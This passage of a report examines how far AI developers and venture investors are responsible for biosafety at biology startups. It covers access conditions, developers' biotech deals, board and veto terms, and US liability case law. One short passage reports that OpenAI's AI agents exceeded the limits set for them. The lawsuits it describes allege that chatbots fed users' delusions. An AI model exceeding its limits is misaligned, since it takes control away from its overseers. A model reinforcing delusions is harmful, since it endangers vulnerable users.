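Most of these conditions protect the model from misuse, and few concern laboratory safety. An organization could have strong passwords and a clear misconduct policy but an exhaust filter that is years out of date. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, for selected institutions, addresses laboratory safety more directly, because OpenAI considers an applicant's "biosafety and security controls" before granting access. A developer that wanted to make full use of its control over access could also ask for an independent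 inspection of the laboratory.

It is also unclear whether Red Queen Bio has to meet any of these conditions. OpenAI did not name the company among the first partners in its launch post for Rosalind Biodefense. Those partners include Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which screens DNA orders, and CEPI, the vaccine coalition that helped launch the Bio Funders Compact.

Even a developer willing to cut off a startup's access to its model has limited power over the startup. The startup can switch to a rival's model, or to one it can download and run itself. The developer can see what the startup asks the model, but may not see what its scientists do in the lab. Cutting off access also leaves the startup with any viruses it already has, and might delay a useful drug. Control over access is therefore better suited to getting a founder to fix a problem than to stopping dangerous work in an emergency.

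Customers also have little protection if OpenAI uses its discretion badly. Buntz points out that the government had just shelved a plan to review the most powerful models before release, and that OpenAI was setting its own terms for early government access. OpenAI also sets the terms for private customers. A company that loses access unfairly might have to rely on OpenAI to reconsider, and if OpenAI grants access too easily, the public may never find out.

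### Other biology deals by AI developers

By December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had made at least four other investments or purchases in biology and drug development. One was an investment in Valthos, a New York software company. The OpenAI Startup Fund led its funding round together with Lux Capital and Founders Fund, according to Built In NYC's *Valthos Secures $30M Seed Funding for AI Biodefense Systems* (2025). MedPath's *Valthos Secures $30 Million to Develop AI-Powered Biodefense Platform* cites Kwon as saying that it was the first biosecurity investment OpenAI had considered. The other three were purchases of whole companies.

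| Developer | Company | Date | Stake or purchase | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Valthos | October 2025 | Joint lead of a $30 million seed round; size of stake not reported | Software that analyses biological sequences and adapts existing treatments |
| Anthropic | Coefficient Bio | April 2026 | Whole company, for about $400 million in shares | AI models for drug research |
| OpenAI | Orchestra Bio | October 2026 | Whole company, for an undisclosed price | AI agents that help to manage drug development |
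| Anthropic | Mithril Medicine | October 2026 | Whole company | A treatment for a rare muscular dystrophy |

A search found no published safety condition for any of the four deals. As with Red Queen Bio, this is weak evidence that no conditions were set. Three of the companies also work mainly with software. Orchestra's agents, for example, track the progress of drug studies and flag likely delays, work that poses no obvious danger of an outbreak.

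Valthos makes software that analyses biological threats and works out how to adapt medicines to them, which the company claims could cut response time from months to hours. Detailed information about which threats existing medicines can't stop might also interest an attacker, so an investor would want to ask who can see the results, even if Valthos never handles a virus.

Developers also support biodefence without buying shares. *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that the British government is putting £100 million into a new laboratory for AI and biosecurity. OpenAI and Anthropic are adding up to £200 million in credits and access to their models, but no cash. Because they have no stake in the laboratory, they would lose less than an investor would by restricting access if it became careless, but they would still have a supplier's duties.

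### From investor to owner

The main argument for leaving safety to the company is that the founders run the laboratory. A minority investor can make this argument, but a developer that buys the whole company cannot, because it can choose the managers, set the safety budget and stop an experiment.

The developer may also absorb the startup. The Decoder's *Anthropic drops 400 million in shares on an eight-month-old AI pharma startup* reports that Coefficient's staff joined Anthropic's healthcare and life sciences division. OpenAI is combining Orchestra's team and technology with Rosalind. After such a merger, the developer is responsible for the team's work as its employer rather than as an investor.

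A sale can also remove the previous investors' safety terms. A fund's negotiated right to inspect a startup's laboratory will normally end when the fund sells its shares, unless the buyer agrees to continue it. The fund may have little reason to insist, since few investors would risk a sale as profitable as Coefficient's over an inspection clause. The venture firm Dimension owned about half of Coefficient and reported a return of 38,513%. If its half was worth about $200 million, it had invested only about half a million dollars.

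Even full ownership doesn't always give a developer control of the laboratory work. Mithril, which Anthropic acquired, had one full-time employee, its founder Cody Tranbarger, according to 金融界's *Anthropic收购一人生物技术公司，拟大幅扩大Claude药物研发规模* (2026). With help from Claude, he coordinated 11 outside laboratories and took a possible muscular dystrophy treatment from an idea to early tests in mice in under 18 months. Mithril's projects are now among Anthropic's first in-house drug programmes. If Anthropic continues to use outside laboratories, it will need contracts that let it inspect them and require them to report accidents, just as a startup would.

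Anthropic also has its own laboratory. Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026) describes how the company's biology work has moved beyond computer evaluations, and The News International's *Anthropic sets up biology lab to expand AI drug research* (2026) reports that the laboratory, in the San Francisco Bay Area, carries out physical experiments. People who think responsibility lies with the company and those who think it extends to investors should agree about this case, because Anthropic both runs the laboratory and funds it.

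Control over model access is a weaker safety check when the developer owns the startup. OpenAI can act as a separate organization checking an independent startup it supplies, but when a developer owns the laboratory, the people who decide on access and the people who want the results work for the same executives. An internal safety team can still refuse access, but people outside the company may not find out if the executives overrule it. Ownership therefore gives the developer more power to make the laboratory safe, but also gives the public more reason to want an outside inspector.

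### The developer's own safety record

Samin objected to OpenAI's role at Red Queen Bio partly because he thought the company put convenience ahead of security. In 2026 OpenAI acknowledged several incidents in which its AI agents exceeded the limits it had set for them, and it paused some of its work while it strengthened its controls.

These incidents involved computer systems, so they are weak evidence of how well OpenAI would judge a laboratory's air filters. Disclosing an incident and pausing work are also steps a good investor would ask a startup to take. But some habits matter in both settings, such as acting on early warnings and accepting costly delays. A developer that repeatedly missed warnings about its own systems would give people reason to doubt that it would notice them at a startup.

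The record matters most when an AI model controls laboratory equipment. Red Queen Bio's robot already follows instructions that a language model translated from plain English. If a developer's agent ran such a robot by itself, keeping the agent within its limits would be part of the laboratory's biosafety. The developer would then be supervising a risk that its own mistakes could cause.

How OpenAI treats the biology customers it already vets would be more direct evidence. OpenAI says in its system card how it reviews applicants and when it can revoke access, but not how many applicants it has refused or how many customers it has cut off. These figures would help outsiders judge how strictly it applies its own conditions.

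A developer's poor record wouldn't reduce what the developer owes to people near the laboratory, but that record would be a reason for someone else to inspect the startup. The developer could pay an independent biosafety expert to do this and send the findings to the startup's whole board and its other investors. The developer would still decide whether to restrict access to its models, but the board and other investors would know if it had ignored a bad report.

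## How much control a lead investor has

An investor that wants to send an independent biosafety expert into a startup's laboratory needs either the founders' consent or a contract that obliges them to let the expert in. American lawyers often draft such contracts from the *Model Legal Documents*, free templates published by the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the industry's trade body. The templates are only a starting point, and the lead investor and the founders negotiate the details. Three of the documents matter most for control. The company's charter contains the main vetoes, the voting agreement settles who chooses the directors, and the investors' rights agreement covers information and inspection.

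These documents are written for investors who buy shares. Many seed investors instead buy a right to future shares, and they usually have no vote until that right converts.

### An invented $15 million round

Suppose a vaccine startup raises $15 million, the size of Red Queen Bio's seed round, and is worth $75 million including the new money. The new investors own 20% of the company, including 13.3% held by the lead, which invested $10 million. The founders own 60%, and employees and earlier backers own the remaining 20%. The board consists of two founders and one director chosen by the lead.

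The founders' 60% stake lets them win any ordinary shareholder vote. But the new investors hold preferred shares, a separate class with extra rights, and the charter requires a majority of that class to consent to certain decisions. The lead owns two-thirds of the preferred shares, so it can block those decisions by itself, although it owns less than a seventh of the company.

Later the startup sells another 20% to a new investor. Every existing stake shrinks by a fifth, so the lead's falls to 10.7%. Its share of the preferred class falls much further, to 29.6%, because the first-round investors now own 16% of the company and the new investor owns 20%, all in preferred shares. If all the preferred shareholders vote together, the lead loses its veto and the new investor, with 55.6% of the class, gains one. The lead could have kept its veto by negotiating a separate vote for the first-round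 shares.

The lead investor could also have bought shares in the second round. Investors often have a pre-emptive right to buy enough new shares to keep their percentage. If the second round raised $40 million, the lead would pay about $5.3 million to stay at 13.3%, and it would still own only 37% of the preferred shares.

The board grows too. Suppose it now has two founders, one director for each of the two lead investors, and one independent director.

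| Founders' plan | What the lead can do after the first round | What it can do after the second round |
|---|---|---|
| Sell the company | Block the sale alone | Block it only with other preferred shareholders |
| Keep a reckless chief executive | Object, but lose the board vote 2–1 | Replace the executive if two other directors agree |
| Do without a $1 million air-handling system | Object, but lose 2–1 | Order the system if two other directors agree |
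| Start growing a live virus | Nothing, unless the contract requires its consent | Stop the work if two other directors agree, or if the contract requires its consent |

The lead can stop a sale more easily than a virus experiment because the usual vetoes exist to protect its money.

### Seats on the board

*Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle* (Ewens and Malenko, 2025) explains that a startup's board hires and dismisses the top executives, approves large budget items and decides whether to propose a sale. A majority of directors could therefore order almost any precaution. A single director can't do that, but sees the board's papers and can ask about accidents in front of the other directors. Founders take a much bigger risk by answering falsely in a recorded meeting than by being vague in an informal conversation.

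The investor cannot simply tell its director how to vote. In Delaware, where many American startups incorporate, directors owe loyalty to the company and all its shareholders, not to the investor that appointed them, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Law Alert*. This usually makes no difference to safety, since an accident would hurt all shareholders. It could matter for the air-handling system in the earlier example, which would cost the company far more than it saved. Directors have a lot of freedom to buy such a system anyway, perhaps to protect the company's reputation, but each must decide that it is right for the company.

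Some investors take an observer seat instead. In a sample clause from Law Insider's *Common use of Observer Rights Clause in Contracts*, the investor's representative may attend every board meeting without a vote, receives the same notices and minutes as the directors, and must keep them confidential. An observer can therefore learn nearly as much as a director but cannot block the board's decisions. Companies also commonly reserve the right to exclude observers while the board takes legal advice, as a board would want to do after a serious laboratory accident.

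### Vetoes

The NVCA's model charter includes protective provisions, which let the preferred shareholders veto certain decisions. These typically include selling the company, changing the charter and issuing shares that rank ahead of the investors' own. Some contracts also require the investor's director to approve a change in the main business. A food-enzyme company might need this approval to move into influenza research, but a vaccine company would not need it to move from a harmless virus to a dangerous one.

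A small shareholder with the right veto can have a lot of power over a company. Mondaq's *When A Board Designee Serves Two Masters* describes a dispute between Porsche's venture arm and Zync, a startup that made entertainment systems for cars. Porsche had invested $2.9 million and held 5% of the shares, one of three board seats, and a veto over specified decisions. According to Zync, Porsche's director blocked outside financing that the company badly needed, and Zync ran out of money and closed. In May 2026 a Delaware court refused to dismiss Zync's claims, which Zync still has to prove.

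A lead with a veto over financing could block new money until the founders replaced a filter. This is crude, since the laboratory could run out of money if the founders refused. It is also legally risky, because the judge in Zync's case held that an investor may not use such a right to force a company to meet its demands by threatening the company with harm. A veto written specifically for dangerous experiments would be easier to use and to defend.

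Ewens and Malenko emphasize that the holder of even a well-written veto can block a decision but can't initiate one. The lead could use its veto to stop the startup from growing a virus, but not to make it hire a biosafety officer. For that, the lead needs a majority of the board or a promise from the company that a court would enforce.

### Information and inspection

Information rights are usually of limited use for monitoring safety. Morrison Foerster's *Common Provisions in Venture Capital Term Sheets* describes them as mainly covering financial statements and the list of who owns the company. An investor might notice from these documents that the startup had halved its maintenance budget, but would not find out that a filter had failed.

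Inspection rights are more promising, because they come closer to a safety audit than any other standard term. Built In's *Founder Cheatsheet* describes them as customary in venture deals. They usually let a large investor visit the premises, examine the records and question the managers at reasonable times, though the company can often withhold trade secrets. Investors below a minimum shareholding often don't get these rights, so the smaller investors in a round may depend on the lead to inspect the company.

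An inspection right doesn't require the founders to report accidents that happen between visits or to fix problems an inspector finds. The lead investor would have to negotiate those duties separately.

### Money the startup still needs

Investors can also hold back part of their money. Kaplan and Stromberg (2003) studied the contracts for 213 investments that 14 venture capital firms made in 119 companies between 1986 and 1999. In almost 15% of these investments, the investors paid only part of the money up front and made the rest depend on the company's later performance or actions. In two investments, they paid 5% up front.

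In about 9% of the financings, the later money depended on a specified action, so a clause that released money once the startup had hired a biosafety officer would be fairly ordinary. A clause that gave the lead control of the board after a serious accident would be new, since no contract in the sample made board control depend on non-financial performance. When contracts let investors gain control of the board, the trigger was nearly always a missed payment to them.

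In 79% of the financings, the investors could demand their money back, typically after five years. That is too slow to deal with a dangerous laboratory, and a startup that has spent the money may be unable to repay it.

A lead investor needs no contract term to refuse to invest again. Most startups in Ewens and Malenko's data raised money about every 1.6 years, so founders soon have to care what their lead thinks. A lead's refusal also makes other investors suspicious, because the lead knows the company better than they do. The threat of refusal works best when the startup is short of cash, and has little force just after a large round or when several other funds want to invest.

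Informal pressure may also change what founders tell their investors more than it changes what they do. Winecoff and Watkins (2022), in *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed 23 entrepreneurs at early-stage AI startups. Many valued scientific rigour and tried to maintain it inside the company, but used inflated marketing language with investors and clients. The interviews were not about laboratory safety, and these founders' private standards were higher than their marketing suggested. With biosafety, founders could easily describe stricter practices than they follow, and a lead investor that relied on conversations alone would have trouble noticing.

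### Who controls startup boards

In Kaplan and Stromberg's sample, venture investors held a majority of board seats in 25% of cases, founders did in 14%, and neither did in 61%. In a company's first venture round, investors controlled only 12% of boards and founders controlled 20%. These figures overstate a lead investor's power because they count all the venture investors in a company as one. The median investment involved four firms, which might disagree about whether a precaution was worth its cost.

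Ewens and Malenko assembled a much larger and newer sample of 7,780 American startups from 2002 to 2017, using regulatory filings and commercial databases. Entrepreneurs controlled 47% of the boards at the first financing, and investors controlled 62% by the fourth. In between, many companies had boards on which neither side held a majority and independent directors could settle disagreements. The median board after the second round had two executives, two investors and one independent director, as in the invented example. A lead that cares about safety might therefore do well to propose an independent director who has run a laboratory.

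Investors in newer startups gained control of the board later. Among startups that first raised venture money in 2003, investors controlled 60% of boards after the second round, compared with about 25% among those that first raised it in 2013. The share controlled by entrepreneurs almost doubled. Ewens and Malenko link this change to the growing supply of private capital, which let founders bargain harder. Their sample leaves out startups funded only by corporate investors, so it is a less reliable guide to deals in which an AI developer invests without a venture fund.

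Founders of sought-after AI companies now get even better terms, according to Mondaq's *When Everyone Wants In*, a lawyers' account of recent deals. Some secure a permanent board majority, even if they stop running the company. Others narrow the investors' vetoes or get vetoes of their own, and founders' shares may carry ten votes each. If the founders in the invented example had such shares, their 60% of the company would give them about 94% of the votes, and the lead's 13.3% would give it about 2%.

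The lawyers stress that this is happening in a narrow part of the market and that standard terms remain the norm elsewhere, but they don't say how many deals are involved. An ordinary vaccine startup probably can't demand such terms, but a famous team combining AI with biology might be able to. Lead investors would then have few formal powers over some of the most capable laboratories.

### Cloud companies that invested in AI developers

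Large investors in frontier AI developers have also accepted limits on their votes. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission, cites public figures showing that Microsoft invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. Public reports indicated that Amazon and Google held non-voting shares.

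The cloud companies nevertheless obtained a good deal of influence. The staff found that they had significant equity, a share of revenue, and consultation, control and exclusivity rights that varied by partnership. Some agreements included board seats that might let them influence the developer. They could also obtain confidential information about how the models performed, and the partners could sometimes place engineers in each other's companies.

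The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their investor's cloud services, which could make it harder to change suppliers. An investor without a vote may still have influence because the developer needs its computers, just as a biology startup may need OpenAI's models.

The main contract terms described in the FTC study cover money, computing power, information and products, and none is a safety condition. This is only weak evidence that the contracts lack such conditions, because the FTC staff were studying competition and left out or disguised confidential details. But if a cloud company can negotiate access to a developer's technical secrets, a lead investor can reasonably ask a startup for its accident reports.

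### Public benefit corporations

Rules that protect the mission of a public benefit corporation such as Red Queen Bio can stop an investor from hurrying the company, but also from slowing it down. A lead investor with no votes can't make the founders rush a clinical trial or abandon a reckless experiment.

The legal form causes little of this problem. A public benefit corporation can give investors the same board seats, vetoes and inspection rights as any other company. In Delaware, its directors must weigh the shareholders' interests, the stated benefit, and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, such as those who live near a laboratory. The directors therefore have a clear reason to buy an air-handling system that would not pay for itself.

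Delaware law also lets shareholders who together own at least 2% of a privately held public benefit corporation sue its directors for failing to balance these interests, while the neighbours cannot. The lead in the invented example could sue with its 13.3%. The case would be hard to win because the law protects directors who make an informed and disinterested decision, but the possibility of a suit might help the lead in an argument with the founders.

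The more serious limits on a lead investor's control come from protections that founders add for the mission, such as non-voting shares or a board they permanently control. If Amazon and Google hold only non-voting shares in Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, they can't vote to replace directors they find too cautious or directors who have become careless. Founders with a safety mission may also be especially sure that they don't need oversight.

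A contract could let the lead investor veto work with dangerous pathogens and send in an inspector, but give it no say over research deadlines. An investor with a competing product could still abuse these powers by delaying the startup in the name of safety. An independent biosafety expert could judge whether an objection was reasonable, which would protect the founders from such abuse and also protect the public if the founders were careless.

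### When influence is enough to create a duty

An investor's responsibility is better judged by what it could find out and change with reasonable effort than by the size of its stake. Porsche held only 5% of Zync but could allegedly cut off its funding, while Amazon put billions into Anthropic and reportedly has no vote.

Nearly every lead investor has enough influence before it signs to bear some responsibility for a startup's safety practices. It can question the founders, ask for reporting and inspection rights, and decline to invest, and the smaller investors will mostly accept the terms it negotiates. So it has a duty to at least question the founders and ask for those rights, even if it will end up with a small stake and no board seat. A follower that invests $100,000 on the lead's terms has much less influence, and might reasonably do no more than ask the lead what it checked.

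After the deal closes, the lead investor's duty depends on the rights it obtained. If it has a director on the board, that director should make sure the board hears about accidents. If it has the right to inspect a startup that handles dangerous organisms, it should use that right. If the founders outvote its director 2–1, that does not by itself mean the lead has failed in its duty, but the lead should consider the vote when deciding whether to invest in the next round.

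Investors have a reason to want fewer rights, because control can make them liable. Refusing a board seat can be proper, for instance when the investor is an AI developer that also sells its model to the startup and wants to avoid a conflict of interest. Refusing information is much harder to justify, because a right to inspect a laboratory is easy to request and gives the investor little control over it. An investor that turned down this right to avoid hearing about broken filters would be like the person in Trusilo and Danks's example who throws a rock without thinking about where it will land. Under the UN Guiding Principles, an investor with too little leverage should also seek more.

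Sometimes the founders refuse to grant these rights. The lead can then invest without them or leave the deal to a fund that asks for less. Investing anyway would be reasonable if the company brews food flavourings. But if it plans to grow live influenza and won't let anyone inspect the laboratory, the refusal is a warning, and the fact that a less careful fund might invest is a weak excuse for ignoring it. The lead might occasionally manage to improve safety informally after investing, but it would still have to answer for funding a danger that it knew it could not check.

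## When the law holds an investor liable

A courier who catches a disease from a startup's laboratory can sue the startup. If the startup has no money left, the courier may want to sue its lead investor instead. Limited liability protects an investor that only owns shares, so the courier must normally show that the investor misused the company, took part in the careless act, or knowingly helped somebody else commit it.

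### Piercing the corporate veil

A court pierces the corporate veil when it ignores the legal separation between a company and its shareholders and makes the shareholders pay what the company owes. The rules differ between states. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), an order in a case about a chatbot, gives Florida's test, which has three parts:

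- The shareholder dominated the company so completely that it had no independent existence.
- The shareholder used the corporate form fraudulently or for an improper purpose.
- This misuse injured the person who is suing.

An investor with 12.5% of a startup would rarely meet even the first condition, since one or two people can own all of a company's shares without a court treating the company as a sham. Paying a company's bills can be evidence of domination. The Florida court cited an earlier case in which a parent company had "complete domination" over a subsidiary that relied on the parent to pay its bills. A lead investor that funds a failing startup from month to month might look a little like that parent. But the courier would still have to prove that the investor had an improper purpose, and rescuing a company doesn't count as improper.

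Megan Garcia, who brought the Florida case, used the veil-piercing argument against the chatbot company's two founders. She alleged that they had set up the company to get around the safety rules at Google, their former employer, and had later returned there, leaving behind a "shell of a company." The court thought these allegations might support piercing the veil, but only to decide whether it had authority over the founders. It let her gather evidence on this and did not find that they had misused the company.

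### Taking part in the dangerous work

Limited liability has never protected shareholders from the consequences of their own acts. If a venture partner visits a laboratory and switches off an alarm because the noise is annoying, a technician injured as a result can sue the partner, and probably the fund that sent the partner there.

*United States v. Bestfoods*, a 1998 Supreme Court decision, distinguishes owning a company from taking part in running it. CPC International, later renamed Bestfoods, owned all of a company that ran a chemical plant near Muskegon, Michigan. Officials later found thousands of leaking and even exploding drums of waste there, and the clean-up plan called for tens of millions of dollars in spending. The government sued CPC under a federal pollution law that makes anyone who operated a polluting facility pay to clean it up.

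The trial court held CPC liable, largely because it owned the subsidiary, chose its directors and put CPC executives in charge of it. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reasoning. Justice Souter wrote in the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, that the trial judge should have asked whether CPC ran the subsidiary's plant. Control of the subsidiary itself was a separate question, relevant to piercing the corporate veil.

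People who work for both a parent and its subsidiary can "change hats", and courts presume that they are acting for the subsidiary when they do its business. The presumption weakens as their behaviour becomes less normal, and is weakest when they do something that plainly hurts the subsidiary but benefits the parent.

The Court also said that monitoring a subsidiary's performance, supervising its finances and setting general policies are consistent with being an investor and should not create direct liability. An annual safety visit and a rule that every portfolio company must have a biosafety officer both seem to fit this description.

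CPC risked liability because of the actions of G.R.D. Williams, its director of governmental and environmental affairs. He held no position at the subsidiary, so he could only have been acting for CPC. The trial court had found that he became heavily involved in the subsidiary's environmental problems and issued directives about how it should answer regulators. The Supreme Court thought this might amount to running the plant, but it did not decide the question and sent the case back for further review.

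An investor sued over an escaped virus would more likely face a negligence claim under state law than one under a pollution statute. *Bestfoods* is still a useful guide, because the Court based its distinction on general principles of corporate law. A parent that keeps perfect records, holds separate board meetings and funds its subsidiary well can still be liable if it supervises the day-to-day handling of hazardous waste.

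### Knowingly helping someone else

A person can owe damages for aiding and abetting someone else's wrong. In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh*, the family of a man killed by a member of ISIS in a Turkish nightclub sued social media companies whose platforms ISIS had used. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the companies. According to Willamette Law Online's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the Court held that aiding and abetting means "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in another's wrongdoing.

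The claim arose under an anti-terrorism law, but the Court drew on older cases about ordinary wrongs. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* notes that Congress had pointed to one of them, *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983). In that case a burglar killed a doctor who had surprised him in the doctor's house. The burglar's partner, Linda Hamilton, had kept the books for his stolen goods for years. She was not at the house and had not planned any killing, but she had to pay damages for the death because she had knowingly helped to run a criminal business in which violence was foreseeable. Financial help can therefore be enough for liability if the helper knows what it supports.

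Knowledge is usually the hardest part to prove in a claim against an investor. The Florida court required actual knowledge of the wrong, and held that carelessness or even recklessness in not knowing was not enough. It said a bank does not have the necessary knowledge if it merely disregards warning signs in a customer's account. It contrasted this with a Ponzi scheme case in which an appeals court held that a bank might have that knowledge because its own fraud investigator had examined the accounts and quickly found unusual activity.

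The help must also be substantial. Courts consider, among other things, how much help the defendant gave, for how long, and how close its relationship with the wrongdoer was. Routine services open to everyone rarely qualify, which is partly why Twitter won. But Frost Brown Todd, a law firm, notes that the Supreme Court left open the possibility of liability for someone who provides a routine service in an unusual way or sells especially dangerous products. That exception might matter more to a company that makes DNA to order than to a venture fund.

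A seed investment is hardly a routine service, because the investor chooses one company and negotiates the terms with it, but the investor usually pays before anything has gone wrong. Its legal position is worse if it learns that the founders are running a laboratory with broken containment and then sends them another $2 million to continue.

### Directors' oversight duties

*In re Caremark* concerns the duties that directors owe to their company. It does not require a fund to monitor the startups it backs. Sengupta and Samani cite the case as an example of investors' legal exposure in their ImpactAlpha article urging investors to check safety. They accept that investors "may not be liable by default", but a reader could easily conclude from their example that funds have a duty to monitor under *Caremark*.

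The Delaware Court of Chancery decided *Caremark* in 1996, after a healthcare company had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. Shareholders argued that the directors should have noticed. The court reasoned that directors must make a good-faith effort to have a system that brings them information about serious legal risks. Delaware courts have since held that directors breach this duty if they fail to set up any reporting system, or if they have one and consciously ignore the information it provides. Both require bad faith, so directors are not liable just because a reasonable system missed a problem.

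In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court applied directors' duty of oversight to a physical danger. Listeria in Blue Bell Creameries ice cream had killed three people. According to the shareholder who sued, the board had no food safety committee, no regular discussion of food safety and no rule requiring managers to report problems. Managers had received alarming test results, but the minutes did not show that the board had heard about them. The court let the case proceed because food safety was central to a company that made only ice cream. Containment is arguably just as central to a startup that grows live viruses.

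A director appointed by a lead investor has the same oversight duty as the other directors. If she never asks how the board would learn about an accident, she may breach that duty, but the fund that appointed her does not. The fund may still have to pay, because funds often promise to cover the legal costs of partners who sit on boards. A corporate investor's own directors also have oversight duties, but they owe these to the corporate investor and would mainly have to watch the risks central to its business.

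The courier gains little from a *Caremark* claim because the claim belongs to the company. Shareholders who bring one are suing on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company. If the startup is bankrupt, its trustee can pursue the directors and use any money recovered to pay creditors, who may include the people the startup injured.

### Lawsuits against investors

No reported American case seems to have held a venture investor liable for an accident at a biology startup. The nearest cases concern healthcare billing, e-cigarettes and chatbots, and in all of them the investor was accused of doing more than investing.

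| Investor and company | Stake | Other role | Result for the investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.I.G. Capital, South Bay Mental Health Center | Control | Majority of the parent company's board | $19.95 million settlement in 2021 |
| Altria, JUUL | 35%, bought for $12.8 billion | Help with sales and distribution | $235 million settlement in 2023 |
| Google, Character Technologies | A note convertible into shares, later withdrawn | Cloud supplier and the founders' former employer | Most claims survived a motion to dismiss in 2025; settlement reported in 2026 |
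| Microsoft, OpenAI | About 27% in late 2025 | Cloud supplier and alleged approver of a release | No ruling on its liability in the Adams case found by December 2026 |

H.I.G. Capital, a private equity firm, bought the South Bay clinics in Massachusetts in 2012. A former employee sued under the False Claims Act, alleging that the clinics had billed the state's Medicaid programme for therapy by staff who lacked the required qualifications and supervision. In May 2021 a federal judge in Boston refused to dismiss the case against H.I.G. before trial. The judge cited evidence that H.I.G.'s people were directly involved in running South Bay and had rejected a recommendation to bring it into compliance. The case was settled that October, so no jury decided whether H.I.G. was liable.

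This case may be the most relevant to a startup with a federal grant. Such a startup could be sued under the same Act if it claimed the money while hiding forbidden gain-of-function experiments. An investor that controlled the startup and chose to let this continue might have to defend itself as H.I.G. did, while one that held 10% and knew nothing about it would face much less legal risk.

In the JUUL cases, thousands of people and many school districts alleged that the company had marketed e-cigarettes to teenagers. They accused Altria, a tobacco company, of knowing about this and helping JUUL grow anyway, including by giving it shelf space in shops. They also sued early investors on JUUL's board, including Nicholas Pritzker and Riaz Valani, alleging that they had personally directed the company's conduct. In 2020 and 2021, Judge William Orrick of the federal court in northern California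 allowed important claims against Altria and the directors to proceed, ruling only that the allegations, if true, would be enough to support those claims.

JUUL settled most of the cases in December 2022, apparently on the directors' behalf as well as its own. Altria settled in May 2023, during the trial of a case brought by San Francisco's school district. It had given up its JUUL shares two months earlier, but it still faced claims over what it had done as an investor. Neither settlement establishes that Altria or the directors broke the law.

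#### Google and Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued the company behind the app Character A.I., its two founders and Google after her son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide at 14. He had spent months using the app, whose chatbots imitate people and fictional characters.

According to her complaint, the founders had built a similar system at Google, which refused to release it on safety grounds. They left in 2021 to start Character Technologies. In 2023 Google supplied the startup with cloud computing and received a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. In August 2024 Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the startup's technology, rehired the founders and gave up the note. TechSpot's *Court lets mother sue Google, Character.ai* reports that Google says it has no ownership stake in the company.

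Google argued that being an investor and service provider could not make it an accomplice. In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida rejected its request to dismiss the case. The court had to assume at this stage that Garcia's allegations were true, and on that basis it allowed two theories of Google's liability to proceed.

The first theory treats Google as the maker of a component. Under Florida law, a component maker is liable if the component was defective, or if the maker played a substantial role in building it into a product that became defective as a result. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app, and that the app could not have existed without Google's specialized chips. The court said it would not have been enough for the app to be similar to technology Google had made public.

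On aiding and abetting, the court relied on Google's own research into the dangers of the earlier system. If the allegations were true, Google might actually have known that the startup was distributing a defective product. The court also found Google's computing services unlike Twitter's, because the company had tailored them to one customer's needs.

This reasoning depends very little on the note. A cloud supplier with no right to shares would have faced much the same claims if it had written the same internal reports and provided the same chips. Garcia's case is therefore better evidence about suppliers than about investors. A frontier AI developer that funds a biology startup often also supplies it with models, which could expose the developer to more liability than its shares do.

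The finding about knowledge was also provisional. Goldman points out in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the court could not yet consider what Google or the startup had done to fix the problems after 2021. Evidence of a fix might later have defeated the claim. Google denied designing or managing any part of the app, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Press reports in January 2026 said the parties had agreed to settle. Tech Justice Law Project, which represents Garcia, still listed the case as active in February, and it is unclear whether the case has ended or on what terms.

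#### Microsoft and OpenAI

In December 2025 a bank acting for the estate of Suzanne Adams, 83, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The bank claims that ChatGPT fed the delusions of her son, who killed her and himself. Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* lists Microsoft among the defendants, along with OpenAI's employees and investors.

According to Fortune (2025), the suit alleges that Microsoft approved a riskier ChatGPT model in 2024 knowing that OpenAI had cut the safety tests short. If the estate proved this, Microsoft would struggle to present itself as a passive shareholder, since shareholders do not normally approve a company's products. The suit also names twenty unidentified employees and investors as defendants. Claims against those investors would need similar evidence of what each one knew and did.

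Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the case has since joined about a dozen others against OpenAI. In April 2026 a federal judge let a separate suit by the son's estate continue at the same time. The judge decided whether two courts could hear overlapping cases, not who caused the deaths. San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) is the order on coordinating the state claims. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (about November 2026) treats OpenAI's legal responsibility as an open question.

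Another case came closer to testing Microsoft's liability as an investor, although it did not concern product safety. Elon Musk alleged that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission and that Microsoft had helped by funding its for-profit business. In January 2026 the judge threw out two claims against Microsoft but let the aiding-and-abetting claim go to trial, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft fail to scuttle Musk's US claims over for-profit conversion* (2026).

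In May an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains that the jury therefore never considered whether Microsoft had aided and abetted anything, and Fortune (2026) reports that the court dismissed that claim too. An investor's money can evidently be enough to bring an aiding-and-abetting claim to trial, but the outcome doesn't show when such a claim would succeed.

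### Three investors and one accident

A hypothetical startup grows live influenza virus to test a vaccine. A safety cabinet leaks during an automated experiment, and a courier and forty neighbours become seriously ill. They can prove that the virus came from the laboratory and that the startup was negligent. Their losses total $60 million, but the startup has only $15 million and no insurance. Three investors each own 10% of the startup.

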